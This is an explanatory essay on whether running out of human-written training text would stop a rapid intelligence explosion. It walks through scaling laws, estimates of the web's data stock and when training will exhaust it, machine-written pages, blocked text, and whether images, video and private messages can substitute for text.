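# Whether running out of human-written training data would prevent a rapid intelligence explosion

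## What the objection claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and each generation builds a better successor faster than the last one did. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. One objection to a rapid explosion is that the supply of human-written training text is limited. Today's strongest AI systems began by learning from such text. On this view, a system that has already learned from nearly all of it has no quick way to far surpass the people who wrote it. Researchers use the term "data wall" for the point at which developers can no longer scale up training by adding new human-written text.

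### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the best-known forecast of the data wall, counts a token as about 0.8 of an English word.

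Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers run an enormous body of text through the model, which assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the token the writer actually used. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Developers average the loss over text that the model has not seen.

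To predict text well, a model must learn more than grammar. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, gave two examples. A model can reliably continue "two plus two equals" only if it can do the sum. If Mary leaves an object in a room, and Chuck takes it away while she isn't looking, a model can continue the story sensibly only if it keeps track of what Mary believes. A model can learn these skills from the text itself, without anyone having to label it.

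As developers add parameters, text and computing power, loss falls along smooth curves known as scaling laws. Amodei told Patel that the average loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, though nobody has a satisfying explanation for why. He said it is much harder to predict when a model will learn a particular skill, such as arithmetic. Parameters and text have to grow together. According to the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget comes from roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, a split known as compute-optimal training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens needs about *C* = 6*ND* operations. Setting *D* = 20*N* gives *C* = 0.3*D*². A developer with a hundred times the computing power therefore needs about ten times the text for compute-optimal training.

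After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. The model receives a problem and works through thousands of steps or more, a grader scores the final solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the score comes from a verifier, a check that doesn't rely on the model's own assessment, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. It needs problems and ways to check answers rather than the prose that pretraining needs. Sutskever added, citing posts on Twitter, that companies by then used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining,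 because long attempts take a lot of computing power and each one teaches the model relatively little.

### What an explosion would require

The objection targets forecasts like the one in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems to automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He estimates that this progress would multiply what a given amount of computing can achieve by more than 100,000.

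Much of the debate concerns a narrower case, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computing hardware grows slowly or not at all. Chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use a better training method right away in the data centre where its AI found it. The scenario assumes that AI can do the whole job of AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) dates the start of the explosion to when an AI company would progress about as fast with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The scenario also assumes that better software can keep raising capability on roughly fixed hardware, and that each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one, since otherwise progress slows.

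Sceptics have long disputed the last two assumptions. The essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* lists the usual reasons: new algorithms may get harder to find, and software progress may depend on computing power that nobody can expand quickly. The data objection concerns a different scarce input, human-written training data.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

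1. AI systems owe their capability to human-written text, and have become more capable by training on more of it.
2. That text is finite, and developers will soon have used nearly all of the useful part.
3. No substitute will arrive at the same pace or with the same quality.
4. So AI systems that try to improve themselves will stall near human level.

The conclusion combines two claims, that progress stalls and that it stalls *near human level*. People reach these claims through different arguments, and they can easily move from one to the other without noticing.

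The quantity version of the objection holds that lowering a model's loss takes more text, so improvement will stop when the text runs out. It assumes that the supply of text is finite and that nobody will find another source of comparable size. In the essay *Will scaling work?*, an invented debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, the Skeptic opens with this argument. The Skeptic says that high-quality language data will run out within a year, while a rough reading of the scaling curves implies that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of that size would need nearly 600,000 trillion tokens, almost 200 times what Villalobos and colleagues estimate for all the text on the web.

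That number is daunting, but it gives no reason to expect progress to stall at human level in particular. If the stock of text had been a thousand times smaller, pretraining might have stalled when models could write only clumsy paragraphs. If it were much larger, the stall might come well above the level of any human expert. The quantity version of the objection also depends heavily on how much a model learns from each page. A model that needed a tenth as much text to learn the same things could go ten times as long before running out.

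The ceiling version is about teachers. It holds that a system that learns by predicting what people write can at best come to know what people know. Here the finiteness of text does no work at all, because an endless supply of human writing would leave the ceiling where it was. What this version needs is a strong reading of the first premise: text has been the source of the models' capability *and* sets its upper limit. The LessWrong essay *Human, all too human* has a clear statement of it. Teaching an AI everything people know might produce human-level intelligence, but superintelligence requires learning things that people don't know, and for that a system must explore and must get feedback from reality on what it tries. (Whether imitation really imposes such a cap is doubtful. A model can, for one thing, combine what many writers knew separately.)

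The two versions also differ in what would count as a substitute for human-written data. Discovering ten trillion tokens of competently written old letters would ease a shortage of text, but it would not raise a ceiling, since the letter-writers knew no more than other people. A program that becomes superhuman at a board game by playing against itself breaks through the ceiling in that game, but it does not help a developer who is short of prose. A reply that succeeds against one version may therefore not answer the other, and much of the public argument consists of such replies.

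A milder relative of the ceiling version claims that good training data becomes harder to get past a certain level, not that anything stops. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best training data obtainable from human experts and their work. Up to that level, a developer can get good data from people who already have the skill, but beyond it someone or something has to construct the data from scratch. Forethought considers this possible but harder.

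### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can describe at least three predicaments, and Forethought, which credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley, keeps them apart.

A shortage of *quantity* means the developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as articles like those on Wikipedia. A shortage of *quality* means the existing examples show the right skill at too low a standard. A developer may have plenty of mediocre solutions to hard mathematics problems but want careful step-by-step ones from experts. A shortage of *coverage* means the skill is missing from the data. Text from the web might contain thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but almost no record of how an analyst builds one.

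The quantity version of the objection is about how much data exists, while the ceiling version claims that no data exists above the standard of the best people. Coverage, meaning whether the data includes the relevant skills, fits neither version neatly. It may matter more than both for a software intelligence explosion, which depends on skill at AI research. Code is abundant, but records of good research judgement, of how an experienced scientist decides which experiments to run and which to drop, are scarce. Forethought counts this scarcity among the plausible obstacles to automating AI research.

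A remark by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, is also most naturally read as a point about coverage. Nature (2024) reported that he said in a talk that February, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on language". He was objecting that language leaves things out, chiefly what a child takes in by looking at the world. If he is right, more text would not help much even if it existed, and progress would stall below human level.

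### How the objection gained force

For most of the history of AI, a shortage of human writing would not have seemed like a problem. Programmers wrote the search procedures and scoring rules of the classic chess machines by hand. Later game-playing systems did learn, but they could generate their own training data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first imitated games by human experts and then played millions of games against itself, as Aschenbrenner recounts in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*. In the second stage, its supply of data depended only on computing power. If general AI had seemed likely to come from systems of that kind, the data objection would have been weak.

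Language models changed this. Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling", in which companies could put money into a known recipe and count on a better model. Part of the appeal was that nobody had to think hard about which data to use, because they used all of it. Pablo Villalobos of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated for Nature that training sets grew a hundredfold in about four years, from hundreds of billions of tokens to tens of trillions. Progress had therefore come to depend on a stock of human-written text that no company could enlarge at will.

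The blogger Nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that high-quality text would soon become a bottleneck. Villalobos and colleagues later forecast that, if trends held, training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They also report that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of scaling stagnating for lack of data at 10%. Amodei told Patel that August that on a naive view the field was "not that far from running out of data", but guessed that this would "not be a blocker" and declined to go into the details. Amodei could see a leading company's unpublished research, but also had a commercial reason to sound confident.

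Aschenbrenner took the risk more seriously in June 2024. *From GPT-4 to AGI* allows for "a very real chance things stall out", which would leave language models about as important as the internet and well short of general intelligence. Aschenbrenner still thought it more likely that the companies would overcome the problem by giving language models an equivalent of AlphaGo's second stage. He expected this advance to solve both the quantity and ceiling problems by getting the models past the data wall and past human level.

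The most quoted statement came that December, when Sutskever accepted an award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he said the field had reached "peak data". A few weeks later, Elon Musk went further and told an interviewer that AI training had "exhausted" the sum of human knowledge during 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

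Neither Sutskever nor Musk supports the whole objection. Both accept that human text is finite but reject the premise that nothing can replace it. Later in the same speech, Sutskever suggested that AI could generate new data and predicted that superintelligence would "obviously" arrive. Musk proposed continuing with synthetic data, which models produce instead of people. People who dismiss the objection outright also reject the premise that human text is irreplaceable. Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data*, published when Microsoft's Phi 3 model was new, predicted that large companies would "easily hurdle the so-called data wall" with synthetic data.

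The more serious recent versions of the objection therefore challenge the substitutes. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* argues that reinforcement learning has only delayed the problem, since developers are fast using up the hard, gradable tasks it requires. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, contends that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI cannot master the process of researching new models without it. Forethought also expects data shortages to slow an explosion, but thinks the delay will be fairly minor. Its researcher Tom Davidson was more optimistic than Reed, telling the same outlet, "The market economy will find a way." Reed's claim is about which skills the data covers, and it is more modest than the conclusion that AI must stall near human level.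 It would hold even if text were unlimited and imitation set no ceiling on ability, so long as the skills of AI research remained poorly recorded.

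## How much human text exists and when training will have used it

The quantity version of the objection depends on how much human text exists and how quickly training runs are growing towards that amount. Villalobos and colleagues estimated both. They define the "data stock" as the total number of tokens of public human-written text that developers could train on. They measure it through the web because developers get most of their training text there.

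### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so the researchers started from Google's index, the catalogue of pages that its search engine can return. To estimate the index's size, they chose 100 words ranging from common to rare, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of web documents, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears in one in a thousand documents and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Because any single word gives a noisy estimate, they took the median over all 100 words, which was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

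The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, once the code and scripts are gone. The researchers took this figure from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web on which most open training sets are based. One token takes up about four bytes. The stock of raw text is then

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page × ¼ token per byte ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published estimate is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, because it comes from a simulation that draws each quantity from its range of uncertainty instead of multiplying the central values. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the page count is uncertain. Common Crawl alone, with about 75 billion distinct addresses, holds around 130 trillion tokens.

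As a check, the researchers also estimated the stock from the number of people online. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, scaled that figure to the number of internet users in each of the other years, and added up the years. This gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole internet. Because that total includes private posts and messages that search engines can't reach, it is an upper bound on the indexed web and rules out only a very large error in the first method.

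The growth of the stock is harder to estimate. Measured by the word-counting method, Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep adding pages. Dead links may cancel out much of the new material (studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year), or Google may drop the least useful pages to keep its index manageable. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year.

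### From raw text to useful text

Much of this text is of little use for training. In one experiment that the estimate draws on, researchers used standard filters to cut raw Common Crawl text to a fifth of its size, then found that models did best when trained on only half of what was left. Adding the other half back was no better than repeating the half they had kept. Other teams filter less strictly, and Villalobos and colleagues are 95% confident that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

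The second adjustment raises the estimate, because a model can benefit from reading the same text more than once, though it learns less from each pass. Experiments have estimated that repetition can at most match the effect of having 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues assume no more than 5 times, because reaching 15 would take many wasteful passes and developers typically make between one and four.

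The result is the effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimate it in their summary at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, while the full paper uses about 400 trillion to project when training will have used it all. The two adjustments nearly cancel. For example, keeping a quarter of 510 trillion tokens and counting each three times gives about 380 trillion.

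In an earlier version of the forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. The estimate grew thirtyfold in two years, and hardly any of that was new writing. Researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections of books and papers, which made the stock of good text about 5 times larger. They had also learned that models can usefully train on the same text more than once, which multiplied the stock by another 2 to 5. The effective stock therefore depends on training technique as well as on how much people have written, and it could change again.

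### How fast training catches up

Villalobos and colleagues estimated future demand for training data by averaging two projections. One extends the historical trend across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, whose training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 (0.38 orders of magnitude) a year. The largest sets in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion.

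The other projection works from computing power. With *C* = 6*ND* and the compute-optimal *D* = 20*N*, the amount of text comes to

*D* = √(20*C*/6).

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would therefore need √(1.67 × 10²⁹) tokens, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ (400 trillion), which is the whole effective stock. The researchers expected the largest training runs to reach this size in 2028. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, after which the second slows because chips, electricity and money limit how far computing power can grow.

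Taken together, they give a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

These dates assume compute-optimal training, but companies with many customers have good reason to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. Smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 214 tokens per parameter, some 11 times the standard ratio of 20. Overtraining by a factor of 5 raises the ratio to 100, but on the same computing budget the model is smaller, so the total amount of text grows only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. That would bring the date forward by a year, to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times the text and would have brought the date forward to 2025. When Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company's profits, they found that the most profitable choice could be anything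 from no overtraining to overtraining by a factor of 100, depending on how customers respond to price and quality.

Progress would continue after the text runs out, because developers can keep adding parameters while training on the same text. In a simple model with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. This would be inefficient, requiring 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, but progress could continue at a slowing rate for another three to six years before a plateau.

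### How much the date depends on each number

Because demand grows exponentially, even large errors in the estimated stock change the date it runs out very little. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock *k* times larger lasts log₁₀(*k*)/0.38 years longer. The 90% interval for the effective stock runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, a tenfold range that shifts the date by only 2.6 years. Keeping 40% of web text rather than 10% adds 1.6 years. If the web has far more non-English text than Common Crawl suggests, as one survey implies, the stock might be 2.25 times larger and last about 11 months longer.

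Even an enormous project to write new training text would help only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Under generous assumptions about the text's quality and how much models could gain from repeating it, this might double the effective stock, but the extra text would last less than ten months.

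The growth rate of training sets matters much more. At 2.4 times a year, they would grow from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 400 trillion in under four years, which is where the 2028 forecast comes from. At 1.3 times a year, the same increase would take more than twelve years. So the best test of the forecast is whether training sets have kept growing as fast as they did before 2024.

### What developers have used since

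Starting from Llama 3 in April 2024, the trend implies training sets of 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and 86 trillion in April 2026. The first figure matches the total of about 36 trillion tokens that the Chinese company Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025, though some of that text was machine-written.

The counts published in 2026 are well below the second figure. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The model's tokenizer can pack several words into one token, so a more ordinary tokenizer would give a count above 15 trillion, about the same as Llama 3 two years earlier. Two models from 2025 used less. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 11.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and about 6.1 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, excluding the much smaller datasets used in the final stage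 of training.

The compute-optimal formula can greatly underestimate how many tokens a small model was trained on if its developers overtrained it. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has about 0.9 billion parameters, and its developers pretrained it on 5 trillion tokens. That is roughly 5,700 tokens per parameter, 285 times the standard ratio. Based only on the computing power used, the formula would have predicted 0.3 trillion tokens.

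These developers don't have the largest budgets, and the companies that do mostly keep their token counts secret. The computing power used in training gives indirect evidence of those counts. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some models that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same statement that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

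By the formula, 10²⁶ operations correspond to 18 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the effective stock. Overtraining complicates this conversion, and so does sparsity. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, has 744 billion parameters, but *GLM-5* (2026) lists only 40 billion as active at a time. The formula's *N* counts only the active parameters, and the best ratio of tokens to active parameters for these models is probably higher than 20. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov guesses 60 for a model that uses about an eighth of its parameters, having previously assumed 120.

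The third complication lowers the estimate. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If half of the operations were used for reinforcement learning, the estimate would fall from 18 trillion tokens to 13 trillion.

Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how much text pretraining would require at each size if it used all of the operations.

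| Tokens per active parameter | 10²⁶ operations | 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal, not sparse) | 18 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 60 (Nesov's guess for a sparse model) | 32 trillion | 122 trillion |
| 100 (not sparse, overtrained 5×) | 41 trillion | 158 trillion |
| 300 (sparse, overtrained 5×) | 71 trillion | 274 trillion |

At 10²⁶ operations, even the combination that needs the most data uses less than a quarter of a 300-trillion-token stock. The larger run would also use about a quarter on the least demanding assumptions, but a sparse and heavily overtrained model of that size would use nearly all of the stock, and the 2027 date for overtrained models would then look about right. Developers keep secret which row applies to their models.

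Still, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most 1/500 of the 5 × 10²⁸ operations forecast for the largest training runs in 2028. That suggests training will use up the available text later than forecast, at least if it is compute-optimal, though one company is weak evidence. Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" models, so others may be larger. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so they may be using more computing power and more text.

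The disclosure also bears on the objection's first premise, which credits gains in capability to more human text. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms instead of more computing power, and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. (Some of those algorithms may well work by getting more out of each page, in which case the text still matters but a given amount of it goes further.)

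There is also direct evidence that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had hit a data wall by late 2026, in the sense of pretraining ceasing to improve. Kaplan published a chart of the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, in reply to a similar one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both show loss falling over time. Developers can measure this loss before any reinforcement learning, so the decline can't be a by-product of that stage. The charts don't show how much of the decline came from additional text and how much from larger models or better methods.

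### Machine-written pages

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a growing part of the web has not been human text. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. It flagged 10% as written or substantially edited by AI. The share among new pages is much higher, because the web holds a lot of old material. Pew estimates it at 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those are not a random sample.

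Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and estimated a much higher overall share, with about 24% of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. A likely reason for the gap between 10% and 24% is that they corrected for AI text that detectors miss and human text that detectors flag by mistake, whereas the Pew figure is the share of pages flagged. Language can't explain the gap, because they found AI text to be more common on English pages than on others. The corrected estimate is probably closer to the truth, although it depends on how well the benchmark texts used for the correction resemble the web.

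Machine-written pages are more common on less prominent websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Harvard and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses and personal sites. The two lowest groups accounted for almost four fifths of the increase since 2021. Bestvater and colleagues likewise found signs of AI in only about 1% of pages on American university and government sites.

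This is a small loss relative to the existing stock. If training datasets kept growing at their old rate, a developer who discarded a quarter of all web text would run out less than four months sooner, and text written before 2022 is unaffected. The main effect is to slow the supply of new human text. If the web grows by 10% a year and machines write a third of the additions, human text grows by less than 7% a year.

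Separating human-written from machine-written text is also increasingly necessary, and it is hard to do well. Pew Research Center compared the free and commercial versions of the detector it used, and they agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are plainly human, which makes agreement easy. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. Any such filter will discard some human pages and let some machine-written ones through. How much those machine-written pages harm the next model is disputed, and the experiments on model collapse provide relevant evidence.

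### Blocked and licensed text

Website owners can also withdraw their text. A site can publish a short file asking automated crawlers to stay away, or forbid crawling in its terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) tracked the spread of these restrictions in C4, a widely used training set made from Common Crawl. In a single year, site owners fully restricted at least 5% of all the tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Counting terms of service, 45% of C4 was restricted.

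By the same arithmetic, losing 28% of the stock would bring the date forward by four and a half months, and losing 45% by about eight. These figures probably understate the effect, because the owners of the best-maintained sites were the most likely to close them, and good text contributes more to training than its share of tokens suggests. But the crawler file is only a request, which a company can ignore, and a block put up today doesn't erase earlier copies. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, although having those copies doesn't settle whether developers may lawfully train on them.

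Some owners are willing to sell access to their text. According to The Star's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data* (2024), OpenAI, Google and others were racing to secure high-quality sources by June 2024, and sometimes paying for them. A licence can give developers access to a closed site or an archive that was never on the open web, but it mostly changes who may use existing text. Villalobos and colleagues noted in June 2024 that the leading companies spent far less on data than on computing power. They expected this to reverse if data became the scarcer of the two, and they expected much of the money to go into finding substitutes for public text.

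## Images, video, private records and experience as replacements for text

Paying people to write is the most direct substitute for public text, but about the least practical. Even ten million full-time writers would postpone the data wall by less than ten months, as calculated above. Villalobos and colleagues think paid writing is worthwhile only in small amounts, for particular kinds of text. The other candidates are photographs, film, private messages, and records of people and machines at work, which either exist already or accumulate as by-products of other activities.

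### Pictures and film

Comparing photographs with text requires estimating how many text tokens each image is equivalent to. Villalobos and colleagues used 30, the geometric mean of 3 and 300. The lower figure comes from an estimate that an image contains as much information as three or more text tokens. The higher figure reflects the programs that feed images to models, which often use hundreds of tokens per image, many of them redundant. At 30 tokens each, a trillion photographs a year for ten years gives the published estimate of 300 trillion tokens. That total includes photographs people take but never publish, many of which stay on their phones.

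For video, the researchers treated each second as one image. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year, and YouTube has about 7% of web traffic. Scaling ten years of uploads to the whole web gave them 1,350 trillion tokens. But their stated inputs imply a larger number:

10 trillion seconds × 30 tokens per second ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,300 trillion tokens.

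The gap arises because the paper puts a decade of YouTube at 100 trillion tokens when it should be 300 trillion. But 30 tokens a second may be far too high, since one second of video looks much like the next. If the useful part is mostly speech, even nonstop talking at 160 words a minute yields only about 3.3 tokens a second, and the total falls below 500 trillion.

If each of these token-equivalents were worth a token of text and training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, adding images and video to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text would delay the data wall by about 20 months, based on the published figures. With the larger video figure, the delay would be about two and a half years.

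Unlike writing, filming is easy to expand. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. Recording continuously for a year, these would capture over 1,000 times as much video as the web now holds. Scientific instruments in astronomy and genomics already produce data on that scale, generating several million terabytes a year, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to roughly a million trillion tokens. But most of it is repetitive or noisy, and nobody knows how much a language model would gain from it.

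### Private messages and closed platforms

Search engines don't index much of what people write. To estimate how much text closed platforms hold, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on a few large sites and divided each figure by the site's share of web traffic. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens imply about 3,000 trillion across all platforms, while Reddit, an open site included as a check, implies only 140 trillion. They settled on an average of 760 trillion, which is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

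Messaging apps hold at least as much. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged fewer than six words. The researchers put this at 165 trillion tokens a year and more than 1,000 trillion in total. (They multiplied words by 0.8 to get tokens when they should have divided, so the correct figure is more than half as large again.)

| Source | Estimated stock, trillion tokens | Basis |
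|---|---|---|
| Indexed web text | 510 | Pages in Google's index |
| Images | 300 | Ten years of photographs |
| Video | 1,350 (about 4,300 from the stated inputs) | Ten years of YouTube, scaled up to the web |
| Closed platforms | 760 | Four sites, scaled up by traffic |
| Messaging apps | More than 1,000 | Meta's daily messages |

Villalobos and colleagues round the platforms and the messages to a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens each and take a high estimate of a quadrillion for the indexed web, for a total of 3 quadrillion. They calculate that this would delay the data wall by about a year and a half. If training sets grew only 1.3-fold a year, tripling the stock would delay it by more than four years.

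Developers are unlikely to get most of this private text. The people who wrote it never expected anyone to train AI on it, and Villalobos and colleagues call such training a grave violation of privacy that would probably face legal challenges. A model trained on it might also reveal personal details to strangers. The text is split among competing companies, so no single training run could use it all. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so even Meta can't read them. Private chat also wouldn't teach a model much that is new, because it is mostly casual conversation, which public forums already supply in quantity.

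### Does looking at pictures improve reasoning in text?

Images and video can replace text only if there is transfer, meaning that training on one kind of data improves performance on another. Researchers call each kind of data a modality. The early experiments were encouraging. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven modalities, including text, speech, images, code and molecules. For a model with *N* parameters and two datasets of equal size, *D*₁ and *D*₂, they fitted

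*L*(*N*, *D*₁, *D*₂) = ½[*L*(*N*, *D*₁) + *L*(*N*, *D*₂)] − *C* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*₁ + *D*₂)^β.

The bracket gives the average loss of two models trained separately. *C* is the most that the two modalities can gain from each other, and the last two terms are the penalties from competing for one model's capacity and training. Those penalties shrink as the model and the data grow, so two modalities that interfere with each other in a small model can help each other in a large one. The formula predicted that competition between speech and text would vanish in a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, and it did. But the formula describes the *average* loss over both modalities, so the whole gain could be in speech, which would not help a developer who is short of text.

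*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a later paper from researchers at Meta and Oxford, measured transfer in each direction separately and found that it ran mostly from text to images. The researchers held one modality at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion of another. Adding text improved image generation and every category of image understanding they tested. Adding image-understanding data slightly lowered language scores, and training the model to generate images had little effect on those scores.

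*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of whether images improve reasoning in text. Its models were all trained on the same 250 billion text tokens, with or without up to 75 billion more tokens of images and accompanying text. The largest model averaged 44.8% on 16 text benchmarks without the extra data and 46.0% with all of it. On questions about mazes and maps described purely in words, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 41.4%, but this may overstate the gain, because the text-only model had scored 40.3% at the previous checkpoint, 25 billion tokens earlier. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 45.0% to 40.8%. There may be a gain in spatial reasoning, but there is no sign of a general gain in reasoning.

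Researchers disagree about whether adding images to the training data helps or hurts text prediction. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to 268 training runs, and in their fit image tokens interfered with text. By their estimate, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens, or 5%. Audio had almost no effect. For the same one-to-ten image-to-text ratio, Wu and colleagues' fit implies that a model reaches a given text loss with about 5% less computing spent on text. At three to ten the reduction is 10%, although total computing rises by 17%. Even if that 10% were entirely a reduction in the text needed, it would postpone the data wall by only about six weeks at the old growth rate.

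Captions may explain part of the disagreement. Khandelwal and colleagues used captioned pictures, while Wu and colleagues also included documents that mix images with ordinary prose. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion text tokens plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, and may have slightly improved them, but adding captioned images did make them worse. The researchers suspect that the captions, which read unlike most web pages, caused this rather than the images. On a second, less familiar body of text, models trained on any of the mixtures did slightly worse than those trained on text alone.

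Repeating training data also helps less for images than for text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that repeating image data can at most match the effect of having twice as much unique data, compared with an estimated three to fifteen times as much for text.

### What visual data adds

Pictures can change how a model works through a problem, even if they hardly improve text prediction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. A model represents each token internally as a vector, or list of numbers. The researchers calculated the difference between the average vector for text and the average for images, then removed the component in that direction while the model solved problems stated only in words.

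Removing one direction from Chameleon-7B, which Meta trained on text and images together, lowered its accuracy at following route instructions on a grid by 27.6 percentage points. Its accuracy on Boolean logic rose by 5.6 points, so the removal had not simply broken the model, and removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar text-only model, lowered its accuracy on the grid task by only 2 points.

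This is good evidence that Chameleon uses something it learned from images when it reasons about space, but it doesn't show that Chameleon reasons better than it would have without them. Some of Alibaba's text-only Qwen models depended on a similar direction, which suggests that models can learn part of the same structure from text alone.

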